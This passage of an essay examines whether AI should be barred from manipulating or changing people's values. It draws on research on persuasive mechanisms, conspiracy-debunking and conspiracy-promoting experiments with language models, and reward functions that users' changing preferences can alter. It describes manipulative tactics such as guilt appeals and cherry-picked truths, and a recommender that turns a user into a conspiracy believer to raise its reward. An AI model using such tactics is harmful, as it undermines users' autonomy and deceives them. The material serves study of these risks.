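Ammann's criterion applies to a whole process, which may take months, but a designer has to decide what an assistant may write in its next reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, apply the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation to single outputs. A rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, while a manipulative one misrepresents information or exploits biases in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Neither definition depends on what the system intends, so a tester can apply both without knowing whether it intends anything.

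El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in the outcome. If an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and that person then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful although the process was fair. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy during the process, even if the outcome is good. The paper concentrates on process partly because people agree about it more readily. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, but hardly anyone thinks an AI should trick either of them.

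The paper names six mechanisms of AI persuasion and ranks them by their risk of harm from the persuasion process itself. It mostly proposes general remedies, such as testing, filtering and further training. The last column of this table gives one step the designer of Ines's assistant could take against each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk | A possible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher | Train it to say that it is an AI and to admit when it is unsure about care services |
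| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, social pressure, threats, false promises | Higher | Hire testers to provoke each tactic, then train a filter on the results |
| Anthropomorphism | Human names, simulated feelings, an expressive voice | Intermediate | Stop it from claiming to be sad or proud |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing too readily | Intermediate | Stop rewarding it for agreeing with her |
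| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, decoys, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate | Make it describe both choices in terms of what she would gain and lose |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to views, mood or personality | Lower | Let it use her father's medical needs, but not her anxieties, to choose its arguments |

Personalisation ranks lowest because choosing reasons to suit a person can be part of arguing well. To recommend a train, an assistant could reasonably mention speed to someone in a hurry and emissions to someone who worries about the climate. But personalisation also makes the other mechanisms more effective, since a system can aim frightening messages at users it has identified as anxious.

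Developers can check whether a model uses these mechanisms by running automated tests such as "Make Me Say", a game in which one AI tries to get a second AI, playing a human, to say a codeword without becoming suspicious. El-Sayed and colleagues also recommend tests with real people, and describe a planned one in which a model tries to get participants to download a harmless fake virus. Written instructions not to manipulate are easy to add but unreliable. Filters given only a few examples of manipulation are easy to fool, while those trained on 100 to 10,000 tend to work better. Most of these measures would leave the model's knowledge and reasoning alone.

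El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that fair and unfair replies are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same conversation. Some appeals to an audience's outlook are also fair. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses conservatives who dismiss warnings about climate change because acting on them seems to require overthrowing capitalism. These conservatives may look at the science with a more open mind if someone presents the problem as a business opportunity, and McKenna argues that any resulting change of view is rational. A rule against all framing would therefore forbid some communication that helps people weigh evidence.

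Canfer Akbulut, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later led the experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, which used much the same distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. The experiments found a weak link between manipulative tactics and influence. For supporters of a ban, this is partly good news, since it suggests that a model might stop using those tactics and still give convincing advice. But it also suggests that removing the tactics may do little to limit how much the model can influence people.

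### Three versions of the advice to Ines

Suppose first that the assistant gives Ines true reasons on both sides. It tells her that her father has friends in his building and that a good home-care service has a place for him, but also that an 81-year-old's health can fail quickly and that she would be a long flight away. After a month she cares less about living near him, and she goes. This is rational persuasion by El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. It is probably also legitimate by Ammann's criterion, since Ines asked for the advice, can check it and can stop whenever she likes. A ban on manipulation would permit both the conversation and its effect on her values.

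Now suppose the assistant mentions the friends and the care service but leaves out the risks. Every statement is still true and relevant, so the advice seems to fit the definition of rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking as a potentially harmful mechanism, and the selection might count as misrepresenting Ines's situation. Ammann's criterion doesn't clearly settle the case either. Ines can end the conversation or ask someone else at any time, but she has no reason to, because she doesn't know anything is missing.

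Finally, the assistant might tell Ines that her father gave up his own chances so she could have an education, and that staying in Lisbon would waste his sacrifice. El-Sayed and colleagues list guilt appeals among the manipulative strategies, and cite evidence that people are more likely to comply when they expect to feel guilty if they refuse. Guilt also makes it harder for Ines to reconsider, so the appeal does badly by Ammann's criterion, though not nearly as badly as the cult's methods. Still, guilt can be a response to a good reason. If Ines had promised her father that she would stay, reminding her would probably make her feel guilty, but it would be fair. A filter that blocked every reply likely to cause guilt would block that reminder too.

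### How far true statements can lead

One-sided advice is the hardest of these cases for a rule about means, because a very able persuader might lead people almost anywhere with true statements and polite argument. Suppose 20 facts bear on Ines's decision, ten for going and ten for staying. Each fact for going doubles the odds that she will go, and each fact for staying halves them. If she starts at even odds and hears all 20, she ends at even odds. If an assistant tells her only five of the facts for going, the odds rise to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If it tells her only five for staying, the probability falls to about 3%.

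(Real facts overlap and differ in importance, and Ines knows some of them already, so the true range would be narrower. A better persuader would also pick stronger facts, which would widen it again.)

People tend to judge methods partly by how well they work. A quiet twenty-minute talk seems fine, while keeping someone awake for days and repeating the same message is brainwashing. Some parents worry about university because they expect it to change their children's values, whatever methods the lecturers use. A sufficiently able AI might achieve by quiet talk what otherwise takes brainwashing. If it can obey a rule about methods and still convince anyone of any claim or its opposite, the rule does not limit the AI's power.

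Several philosophers doubt that rational persuasion is always innocent. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) deliberately define it strictly. A persuader rationally persuades someone to adopt an attitude if they bring this about only by giving reasons for it, the person adopts it because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Only openly stated reasons count, which excludes threats, bribes and images that flash by too quickly to notice. Mitchell and Douglas argue that even this kind of persuasion can be wrong, unless something more important justifies it, because it can share the features that make manipulation wrong, such as interfering with a person's ability to decide for themselves, leading them to give reasons the wrong weight, and treating them as less than an equal. They add that online settings can make such persuasion more common,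 more harmful or more widespread.

There is also disagreement about whether giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. The philosopher George Tsai holds that it can be, if the persuader acts from concern and distrust, conveys that the other person can't reason well enough, and gets in the way of their thinking for themselves. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, argues that offering arguments without manipulation is not paternalistic. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means that it interferes in someone's inquiry for the good of their beliefs. An assistant could interfere in this way even while giving both sides. If it met each of Ines's doubts with six well-organised considerations before she had finished thinking,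 she might never work out a view of her own.

Arguments can also put pressure on people because of who presents them. McKenna, following Tsai, notes that it is hard to separate the force of an argument from the influence of the person making it. Some philosophers therefore worry that rational persuasion can be coercive when one side has much more power. For example, an employee may find it hard to reject a manager's good argument for working on Saturday. An assistant has no such authority over Ines, but a long record of good advice could put similar pressure on her.

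In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna asks what would be wrong with AI that gave people only genuine arguments. The paper is partly a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who fears that AI will become "hyper-persuasive". McKenna considers this fear alarmist, arguing that people are naturally wary of being misled and that persuasion is inherently difficult. McKenna relied on studies of models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. McKenna also denies that it is irrational to be persuaded by an AI. Someone who hears a chatbot's good arguments against higher taxes on the rich, thinks them over and becomes less sure of their view has responded to new evidence.

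McKenna's main worry is about who supplies the arguments, and it applies even if AI is no better at arguing than people. On most disputed questions, there are good arguments for several incompatible conclusions. Nobody can think of them all, so people rely on one another, and on universities and the media, for a fair sample. AI can argue for almost any side on request, as the Sophists of ancient Greece reputedly did for money, and it can produce arguments in enormous quantities. Only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems, so they could largely determine which arguments people come across, even if every argument was sound.

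### Forbidding selective truth

Supporters of a ban on manipulation can reply that the ban should also cover selective truth. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives them a definition. In his example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her strong pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him hesitate, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Bob has no strong reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" because Anna uses only reasons she believes in but controls which ones Bob gets to consider.

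Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her conclusion is true. Bob has not agreed to hear an edited case. Anna treats him as unable to weigh the evidence and takes over his decision about what to believe. If he discovers the missing facts, he may drop his new belief and stop trusting her. The method would also lose much of its force if she told him about it.

People still don't always have to say everything they know. When time is short, Anna may concentrate on the points she thinks are best. A lawyer or salesperson who presents one side isn't guilty of rational manipulation either, because listeners know what to expect. Ines's assistant would struggle to use either excuse, because it has a month to mention the risks to her father and she thinks of it as an adviser. Breakey warns that many situations are ambiguous, such as buying a car from a best friend who sells them. Ines would be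 in much the same position if her assistant's maker earned a fee from recruiters.

If the assistant told Ines that it would argue only for Toronto, that alone would make it less persuasive. She would know that it would have found five good facts for going whatever her situation was, so those five would be much weaker evidence that she should go. A rule could therefore allow one-sided argument when a user asks for it, as when Ines wants a strong cover letter, and otherwise require the assistant to give both sides.

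Such a rule would need a standard for what an assistant must mention. On Breakey's account, that would be whatever the listener would consider relevant, even if the speaker thinks it misleading. This standard is fairly easy to apply to Ines, who would obviously want to know about the risks to her father's health. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that a health service uses to encourage vaccination, because a worried parent might consider a single alarming case highly relevant while a doctor might think it would only mislead. McKenna predicts that people will disagree about whether a given use of persuasive AI meets any such conditions, and that the conditions will become another thing political opponents fight over.

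The rule would also have to work without evidence of intent. Breakey's definition requires the speaker to leave something out deliberately, but an assistant might omit the risks only because users gave higher ratings to cheerful answers. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes informing from persuading by the communicator's intentions and whether the communication pushes in a particular direction. For an AI, direction is much easier to test than intent. Developers could invent a thousand users with Ines's dilemma, have half of them live in Toronto with an offer from Lisbon, and check whether the assistant favours one city or favours leaving home.

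Checking single conversations is harder, because a transcript doesn't show what the assistant left out. A filter could recognise a threat or a guilt trip from a few lines, but to catch an omission it would need its own list of the main considerations. A second model could write that list before the conversation began, though a model from the assistant's own developer might miss the same things. The check would also have to cover the whole month, because an assistant might reasonably spend one evening on just the job, but not thirty evenings.

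Even an assistant that mentioned everything could have some influence. Breakey doesn't count it as rational manipulation to emphasize the points one considers strongest. In the example with 20 facts, suppose the assistant mentions all of them but describes the ten for going so vividly that each multiplies the odds by 2.3 instead of 2. Ines's odds of going rise from even to about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If the assistant does the same with the facts for staying, her chance of going falls to about 20%. On these figures, a duty to mention everything would narrow the range over which the assistant could move her chance of going from 3–97% to 20–80%.

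A good teacher or a close friend may have as much influence, and supporters of the ban can accept it on the same terms. But a friend advises only a handful of people, who also have other friends with different views. If one assistant nudged millions of users slightly in the same direction, each conversation could pass the test, and only someone who compared many of them would notice. The company running the assistant would be best placed to do that, but it might have chosen that direction itself.

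## The case against any limit on persuasive ability

A ban on manipulation wouldn't limit AI's persuasive ability, but it would still treat AI's influence on people's values as a danger. Some critics doubt that this influence needs special treatment. Values change in every generation with or without AI, and some ought to change. People also benefit from being talked out of their mistakes. Opponents of any cap on AI's persuasive ability don't have to defend lying, and can still support ordinary laws against fraud.

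### Values have always changed

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has argued for more than a decade that much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he quoted a warning that AI systems would surpass humans in areas like science, strategy and "social charisma", and might destroy what humans value. He replaced the references to AI with "descendants", and the passage still made sense. He argued that older generations often dislike the values of younger and more powerful ones, and that the faster things change, the more the generations alive at one time will differ.

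Hanson thinks values have already changed enormously. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases several debates in which Hanson defended this claim. Hanson's examples include that people no longer worship their ancestors' gods or respect their family lineages, that they talk back to authority, and that they care more about romance than family devotion. He also thinks that farming gave people different values from foragers, and that people have partly returned to foragers' values as they have grown richer. He thinks these changes happened mostly because people's circumstances changed, some cultures spread at the expense of others, and most people went along with the world around them, not because people reasoned their way to new values.

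In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He takes the book to argue that nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful, and that they will therefore probably kill people and create little of value. Hanson replies that this argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones.

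Hanson considers two reasons for treating AI differently from human descendants. First, AI might change faster, but he expects human culture to change values quickly too, and he doubts that calendar time is the right measure. He would rather compare the change with how much the creatures undergoing it live through in that time. Second, human desires might be less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture already makes people very pliable. He also suggests that people may have a long time to respond to AI systems' behaviour and reward what they like, so they needn't settle everything at the start.

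Hanson's essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) is mainly about AI systems with values of their own. He calls them humanity's descendants because their makers are giving them human tendencies such as humour, friendship and a respect for law. He mentions AI's influence on people only briefly, when he complains that some supporters of regulation "seek to control what humans who hear AIs might believe", but his argument extends naturally to it. Cheap flights and foreign job markets have probably led many people to care less about living near their parents. Someone who would stop an AI assistant from having that effect on Ines, but would not restrict flights or job markets, needs to explain the difference.

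AI may differ from past influences on values because it could push everyone the same way. Suppose 100 independent influences, such as teachers, novels and employers, each move a society's values one step at random, either towards or away from family duty. Most of these steps cancel out, leaving a typical net movement of about √100, or ten steps. If 100 copies of one assistant all push in the same direction, the society moves 100 steps. Hanson could answer that past influences weren't independent either, since farming seems to have pushed many societies in similar directions. But a company might choose how its assistant changes people's values, which nobody could do with farming.

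The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reply in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He grants Hanson's history for the sake of argument, and supposes that even without AI, human values would drift until future people created a world worthless by present standards. That would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to steer it more, rather than to worry less. Nor would this drift make the changes AI causes harmless.

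Carlsmith wants steering to leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, so it need not fix today's values for ever. He also rejects the common argument that steering is wrong because people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on them. He rejects it because almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, as even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be.

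Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would be glad they hadn't made later people more like them. Aristotle defended slavery. If a good explanation of why slavery is wrong would have convinced him, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith points out that if the Greeks would have remained horrified even after reflection, following their example seems likely to lead to a future that horrifies us.

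Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future values. In his next essay, he describes how someone who thinks even a small difference in values would ruin the future would have to distrust everybody else, and then their own later self, who might read a book or fall in love. This is a problem for anyone who would keep AI below the point where it can change values at all, but much less of one for someone who objects only to changes that people would reject on reflection.

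According to Lantz, Hanson most fears that people will coordinate worldwide to prevent change, and that civilisation will never leave the solar system and will slowly decay. But he doesn't assume that change is always good. In a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *EP 235 – Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he said that the winners of fights over values tell stories about why everyone should welcome the result, and asked how far people can trust those stories. His argument therefore shows that a limit on AI would address only one cause of a much wider problem, not that AI's influence is harmless. That is a weaker objection, since most safeguards address only one cause of a problem.

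### Arguments that improve people's values

Carlsmith's example of Aristotle suggests a second reason to oppose a limit. People's values may be mistaken, and hearing a good argument is one way to find out.

Suppose people in Liverpool in 1785 had AI assistants that couldn't change anyone's values. If a merchant with the ordinary values of his trade asked whether to invest in a slaving voyage, his assistant could estimate his profit and warn him about storms, but it couldn't persuade him that the people chained below deck mattered as much as he did. People today don't know which of their own values will one day look as bad as his. Ammann takes much the same argument from Mill.

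Abolitionists changed people's minds without any help from AI, and a limit on AI would still let people argue with each other. The limit would do more harm, though, if people came to do much of their thinking with AI. Without an assistant, a merchant considering a slaving voyage might have talked it over with a Quaker neighbour who thought the trade was wicked. If he asks an assistant instead, and it can't argue the neighbour's case forcefully, he may never hear that case put well.

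Hanson's view of history weakens this argument. According to Lantz, Hanson considers argument a relatively weak cause of changes in values. If he is right, a limit on AI's arguments would prevent little moral progress, but also little harm. An AI might still change people's values without arguing, by becoming part of the world they go along with. Opponents of a limit who stress that values drift for reasons unrelated to argument therefore have a weaker case that limiting AI's arguments would hold back moral progress.

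The same ability also serves bad causes, so making both sides more persuasive helps only if the better side gains more. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, and a persuasive AI could have helped plantation owners make that argument more convincingly.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this for factual claims in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

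For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was free to lie. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

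In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary version of the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This had a large effect on how well it promoted the theories, but little effect on how well it argued against them.

| Instructions to ordinary GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
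| Accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Suppose half of the people who are unsure about a theory talk to a model that promotes it and the other half talk to one that argues against it. When the models can lie, average belief falls by only (12.9 − 11.9)/2, or half a point. When they must be accurate, it falls by (11.0 − 4.6)/2, or 3.2 points. In these experiments, better arguments gave truth a clear advantage in average belief only when both models had to be accurate.

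Even then, the model could mislead people. The fact-check rated only 5.9% of the model's claims for the theories as clearly false, yet belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. The model may have raised belief partly by selecting true facts that made a false theory look better.

Some of the other results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The researchers later told participants that the model had misled them, and had the model rebut its false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

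A rule about accuracy is harder to apply to values, because nobody can check a moral argument the way they can check a statistic. Such a rule would still have helped in 1785 wherever defenders of the slave trade relied on false claims about the voyages or the people enslaved. It would have done little against a merchant who accepted the facts and didn't care. The evidence that better arguments favour truth therefore supports the hope of moral progress mainly in disputes that depend on facts.

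### People who were glad to be wrong, or at least less sure

Those experiments took their method from an earlier study with a more hopeful purpose. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a language model could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met deep psychological needs and would therefore resist evidence. The researchers suspected that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence about their particular theory.

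In one study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each described a theory and explained what they found convincing about it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those points in conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The effects in the study's two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers varied), which is unusually large for an attempt to correct such beliefs. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

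In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the study, which it had published. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, which it began evaluating. They said the new results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

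The original researchers have also repeated the work with new participants. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand report two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In one, 336 believers discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and their average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale. Among people who talked to the model about an unrelated topic, it fell 1.4 points. Of those who first thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

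The other experiment, which used GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants warned that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies cut to about half the length | 13.8 |
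| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the original. The groups were too small to reliably detect differences of less than about six points, so a warning, for instance, may still weaken the effect somewhat. But the results suggest that the model changed people's minds mainly by giving them relevant facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, also supports this, because the conversations still reduced those beliefs when participants thought the AI was human.

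These results help the case against a limit. If the model persuades people mainly with facts, its influence is hard to call a trick, and a cap on it would also hold back good evidence. The results also suggest that a developer might get much the same benefit from a system that only informs people. Costello and his co-authors think that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but no human knows enough about every theory a believer might bring up.

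Similar conversations have worked in politics. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. In one version of the conversation, the AI tailored its reply to the information behind a person's claim. In another, it also took account of the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did significantly better than the other. The people who had been most convinced of fraud changed most.

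Citizens who agree on whether an election was fair have a better basis for arguing about everything else. However, all these experiments measured beliefs. They don't show that participants went on to make better decisions, or that public debate improved. The researchers also mostly chose to correct beliefs on which the evidence was clear, while an assistant in ordinary use would face many questions on which the evidence is unclear.

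### Adults who want a frank adviser

Opponents can also object that a limit is paternalistic because it restricts adults for their own good. Suppose Ines asks her assistant whether she is really staying in Lisbon for her father or because she is afraid to leave. She wants an honest answer and knows it might change what she cares about. An assistant that couldn't change her values would have to avoid the question or answer too weakly to make a difference. Ines might reasonably feel that someone else had decided what she could handle.

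A survey gives some idea of how many people want such an adviser. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed older answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had been asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, which 49% mentioned. The most disliked trait was influencing users, which 18% opposed and only 12 people, or about 1%, requested.

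People gave two main reasons. Some wanted to make up their own minds and asked the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried that companies, governments, religious bodies or a system's designers might bias the AI. Of these, some complained of a Western or "white male eurocentric viewpoint", and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

The 18% figure is fairly rough. It combines people who objected to persuasion with people who objected to bias, and two researchers who classified the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Most people didn't mention influence, but that doesn't mean they would welcome it.

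Of the 162 people who mentioned restrictions on what AI may say, 38 opposed them. Some called the restrictions censorship or found the AI's answers "watered down", and a common theme was wanting the truth even if "it hurts". This is close to what Ines is asking for.

What the two groups want may be compatible. Someone who wants to make their own decision objects to an AI that pushes them, but might not object to one that could change their mind if they asked it to. Some respondents made this distinction themselves, ruling out a behaviour unless the user requested it. A rule about behaviour could allow an assistant to be neutral by default and frank on request, but a limit on ability couldn't. The survey therefore supports restraint in how AI behaves more than it supports a cap on its ability.

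Supporters of a limit have two good replies to the charge of paternalism. First, Ines isn't the only person affected. Her father would live with the result of her changed values without ever having spoken to the assistant, and if millions of voters changed their values, everyone else would live with the result too. Restricting people to protect others isn't paternalism. Second, agreeing to hear frank advice doesn't mean agreeing to whatever values result from it. Ines can't know in advance what she will care about after a month of frank conversations, which may also change how much frankness she wants. But people accept the same uncertainty when they go to university or enter therapy, and few would stop them. The first reply seems stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to overrule Ines about her own life.

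### Changed values and corrected beliefs

Many of the benefits above don't depend on changing anyone's values. Someone who drops a false belief about election fraud can go on valuing fair elections. A limit aimed only at values could in principle still let an assistant talk people out of such beliefs, or tell Ines about a good home-care service.

Other cases are harder to classify. An AI that persuaded people to give to charity in an experiment might have done so by telling them how much their money would achieve or by making them care more about strangers. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory. Some discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to correct the belief. Their belief fell substantially relative to the comparison groups, and those who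 had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

These participants may have disliked Jews partly because of false beliefs about them. In that case, their dislike faded with those beliefs, and their deeper values stayed the same. But a test that only asked people how they felt about a group before and after the conversation would record this as a change in values. A limit that relied on such a test could stop an AI from reducing prejudice, even if the AI only corrected factual errors. A looser limit that let the AI state any accurate fact would protect this benefit, but would also let it use accurate facts to change people's values.

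The campaign against the slave trade involved changing both what people knew and what they valued. From 1788, British abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders could pack people into its hold. An AI with a limit on its ability to change values could still have shown a Liverpool merchant that diagram. If he already cared about suffering but had never pictured the voyage, it might have changed his mind. If he knew all about the hold but thought the people in it didn't count, he needed different values, and the limit would have left someone else to persuade him.

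## Whether an AI can leave human values unchanged

A rule that an AI must not change people's values makes sense only if there is some answer to what those values would otherwise have been. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether an assistant changed what someone cares about, or by how much.

An AI that takes its direction from human values while also influencing them could end up following its own influence. A magnetic compass has a similar problem in a vehicle with a strong magnetic field, because the needle turns with the vehicle and a driver who trusts it may go in small circles. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop of this kind. Language models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and later learn from what the users write. The paper reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT models came out, which fits this account but doesn't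 rule out other causes.

An AI could take great care not to affect people's values, but it is unclear what those values would be if left undisturbed.

### Candidate baselines

One possible baseline for values untouched by modern influence is what people would value if they had grown up in the conditions in which humans evolved, in a band of hunter-gatherers on the African savanna. But these people would have had no reason to form views on pensions or emigration. Hunter-gatherer cultures also differ widely, so someone would still have to choose which one to use as the baseline.

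A more natural baseline is the values people would hold today if AI weren't affecting them. But nobody can survey people in a hypothetical world, and their values would depend on how one imagines AI's absence. A humanity that had banned AI would presumably be more cautious than the real one, so its values would differ for that reason too. Imagining instead that AI exists but is designed to have no effect doesn't help much. Even simple chess programs changed how people think about chess. A widely used assistant would affect people whatever it did, and its designers could only choose how it affected them.

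Developers could avoid these hypotheticals by using the values people held at a fixed date, just before the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If superintelligence arrives in the late 2020s, the internet will contain an enormously detailed record of those values. But people at that date will have had little experience of choices that later technology may offer, such as editing their children's genes or living mostly in virtual reality. Their views on these choices will be naive, and the problem will get worse over time. Fixing the date also preserves the prejudices of that time, so an assistant built this way in 1785 would still be serving the slave merchant's values.

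Averaging people's values over a long period would make the baseline steadier, but mostly by delaying its movement. Suppose an AI shifts some value by one point a year, and the baseline is the average of the past 20 years. Once the shift has gone on for 20 years, the baseline is about ten points behind and also moves by one point a year, so it doesn't limit how far the AI can eventually shift people's values. The delay might still be useful alongside another safeguard, since it gives people time to notice. An average over everyone who has ever lived would hardly move, but only about one in 14 of those people is alive now. It would therefore give a lot of weight to societies that knew nothing of science. It would also include people whose values nobody can find out, such as those living in North America at the end of the last ice age.

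In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a hypothetical baseline called "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This wouldn't preserve the merchant's prejudices if they depended on ignorance. But an AI using this baseline would have to predict how human culture would develop, which is hard because small differences in a culture can grow into large ones. It would also have to predict the discoveries and decisions of future AI systems, including its own. At best it would probably get a range of possible future values, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

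These problems are worst over decades. To measure the assistant's effect over a few weeks, a researcher could recruit 2,000 people who face a decision like Ines's, give a random half of them the assistant, and compare the two groups. The group without the assistant would be a usable baseline, at least for the average effect, though its values might shift too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversation with a language model briefly shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, and that the comparison group also moved, by less and in a different direction. Such experiments will also become harder to run as AI spreads, because people without an assistant will live among people who have one.

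### Comparing an AI with one that does nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers often describe a decision problem by listing the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which they call θ. An action can change both the world and θ, so a person may score the same step differently today and next month.

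In this framework, θ includes a person's values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge things. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function. But they doubt that the methods AI systems use to learn what people want can reliably tell the two apart.

They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. The system influences a person if

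P(path of θ over time | system) ≠ P(path of θ over time | inaction).

By this definition, any difference counts as influence, however small. It is also unclear what would count as inaction for an assistant. If Ines asks whether she should go and the assistant replies that it can't advise her, the refusal may affect what she decides. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar problem in one of their examples, a feed that must always show something. They had to pick one kind of content as the default, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

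### Bob's videos and Diana's exercise

Even if these problems were solved, and the system knew exactly how every possible version of a person would judge every action, it would still need a rule for deciding which version's judgement to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, each a possible definition of alignment, and one of their small examples shows how these rules can fail.

A recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his ordinary self. Each version of Bob would score the system's actions as follows, including the actions it takes while he is the other version.

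| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Take a period of three weeks with one action each week. If the system leaves Bob alone throughout, he scores it 10 each week, for a total of 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every week, ordinary Bob scores the first week −100, but he is then a believer and scores the next two weeks 100 each. The total is 100, so a system that adds up his scores as he gives them will turn him into a believer. The eight rules give these results when Bob starts as his ordinary self:

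| Whose judgement the system follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Makes him a believer |
| Bob's at the end, applied to the whole period | Makes him a believer |
| Bob's at the start, applied to the whole period | Leaves him alone |
| That of the person he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone |
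| Bob's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| That of one version of Bob chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone |

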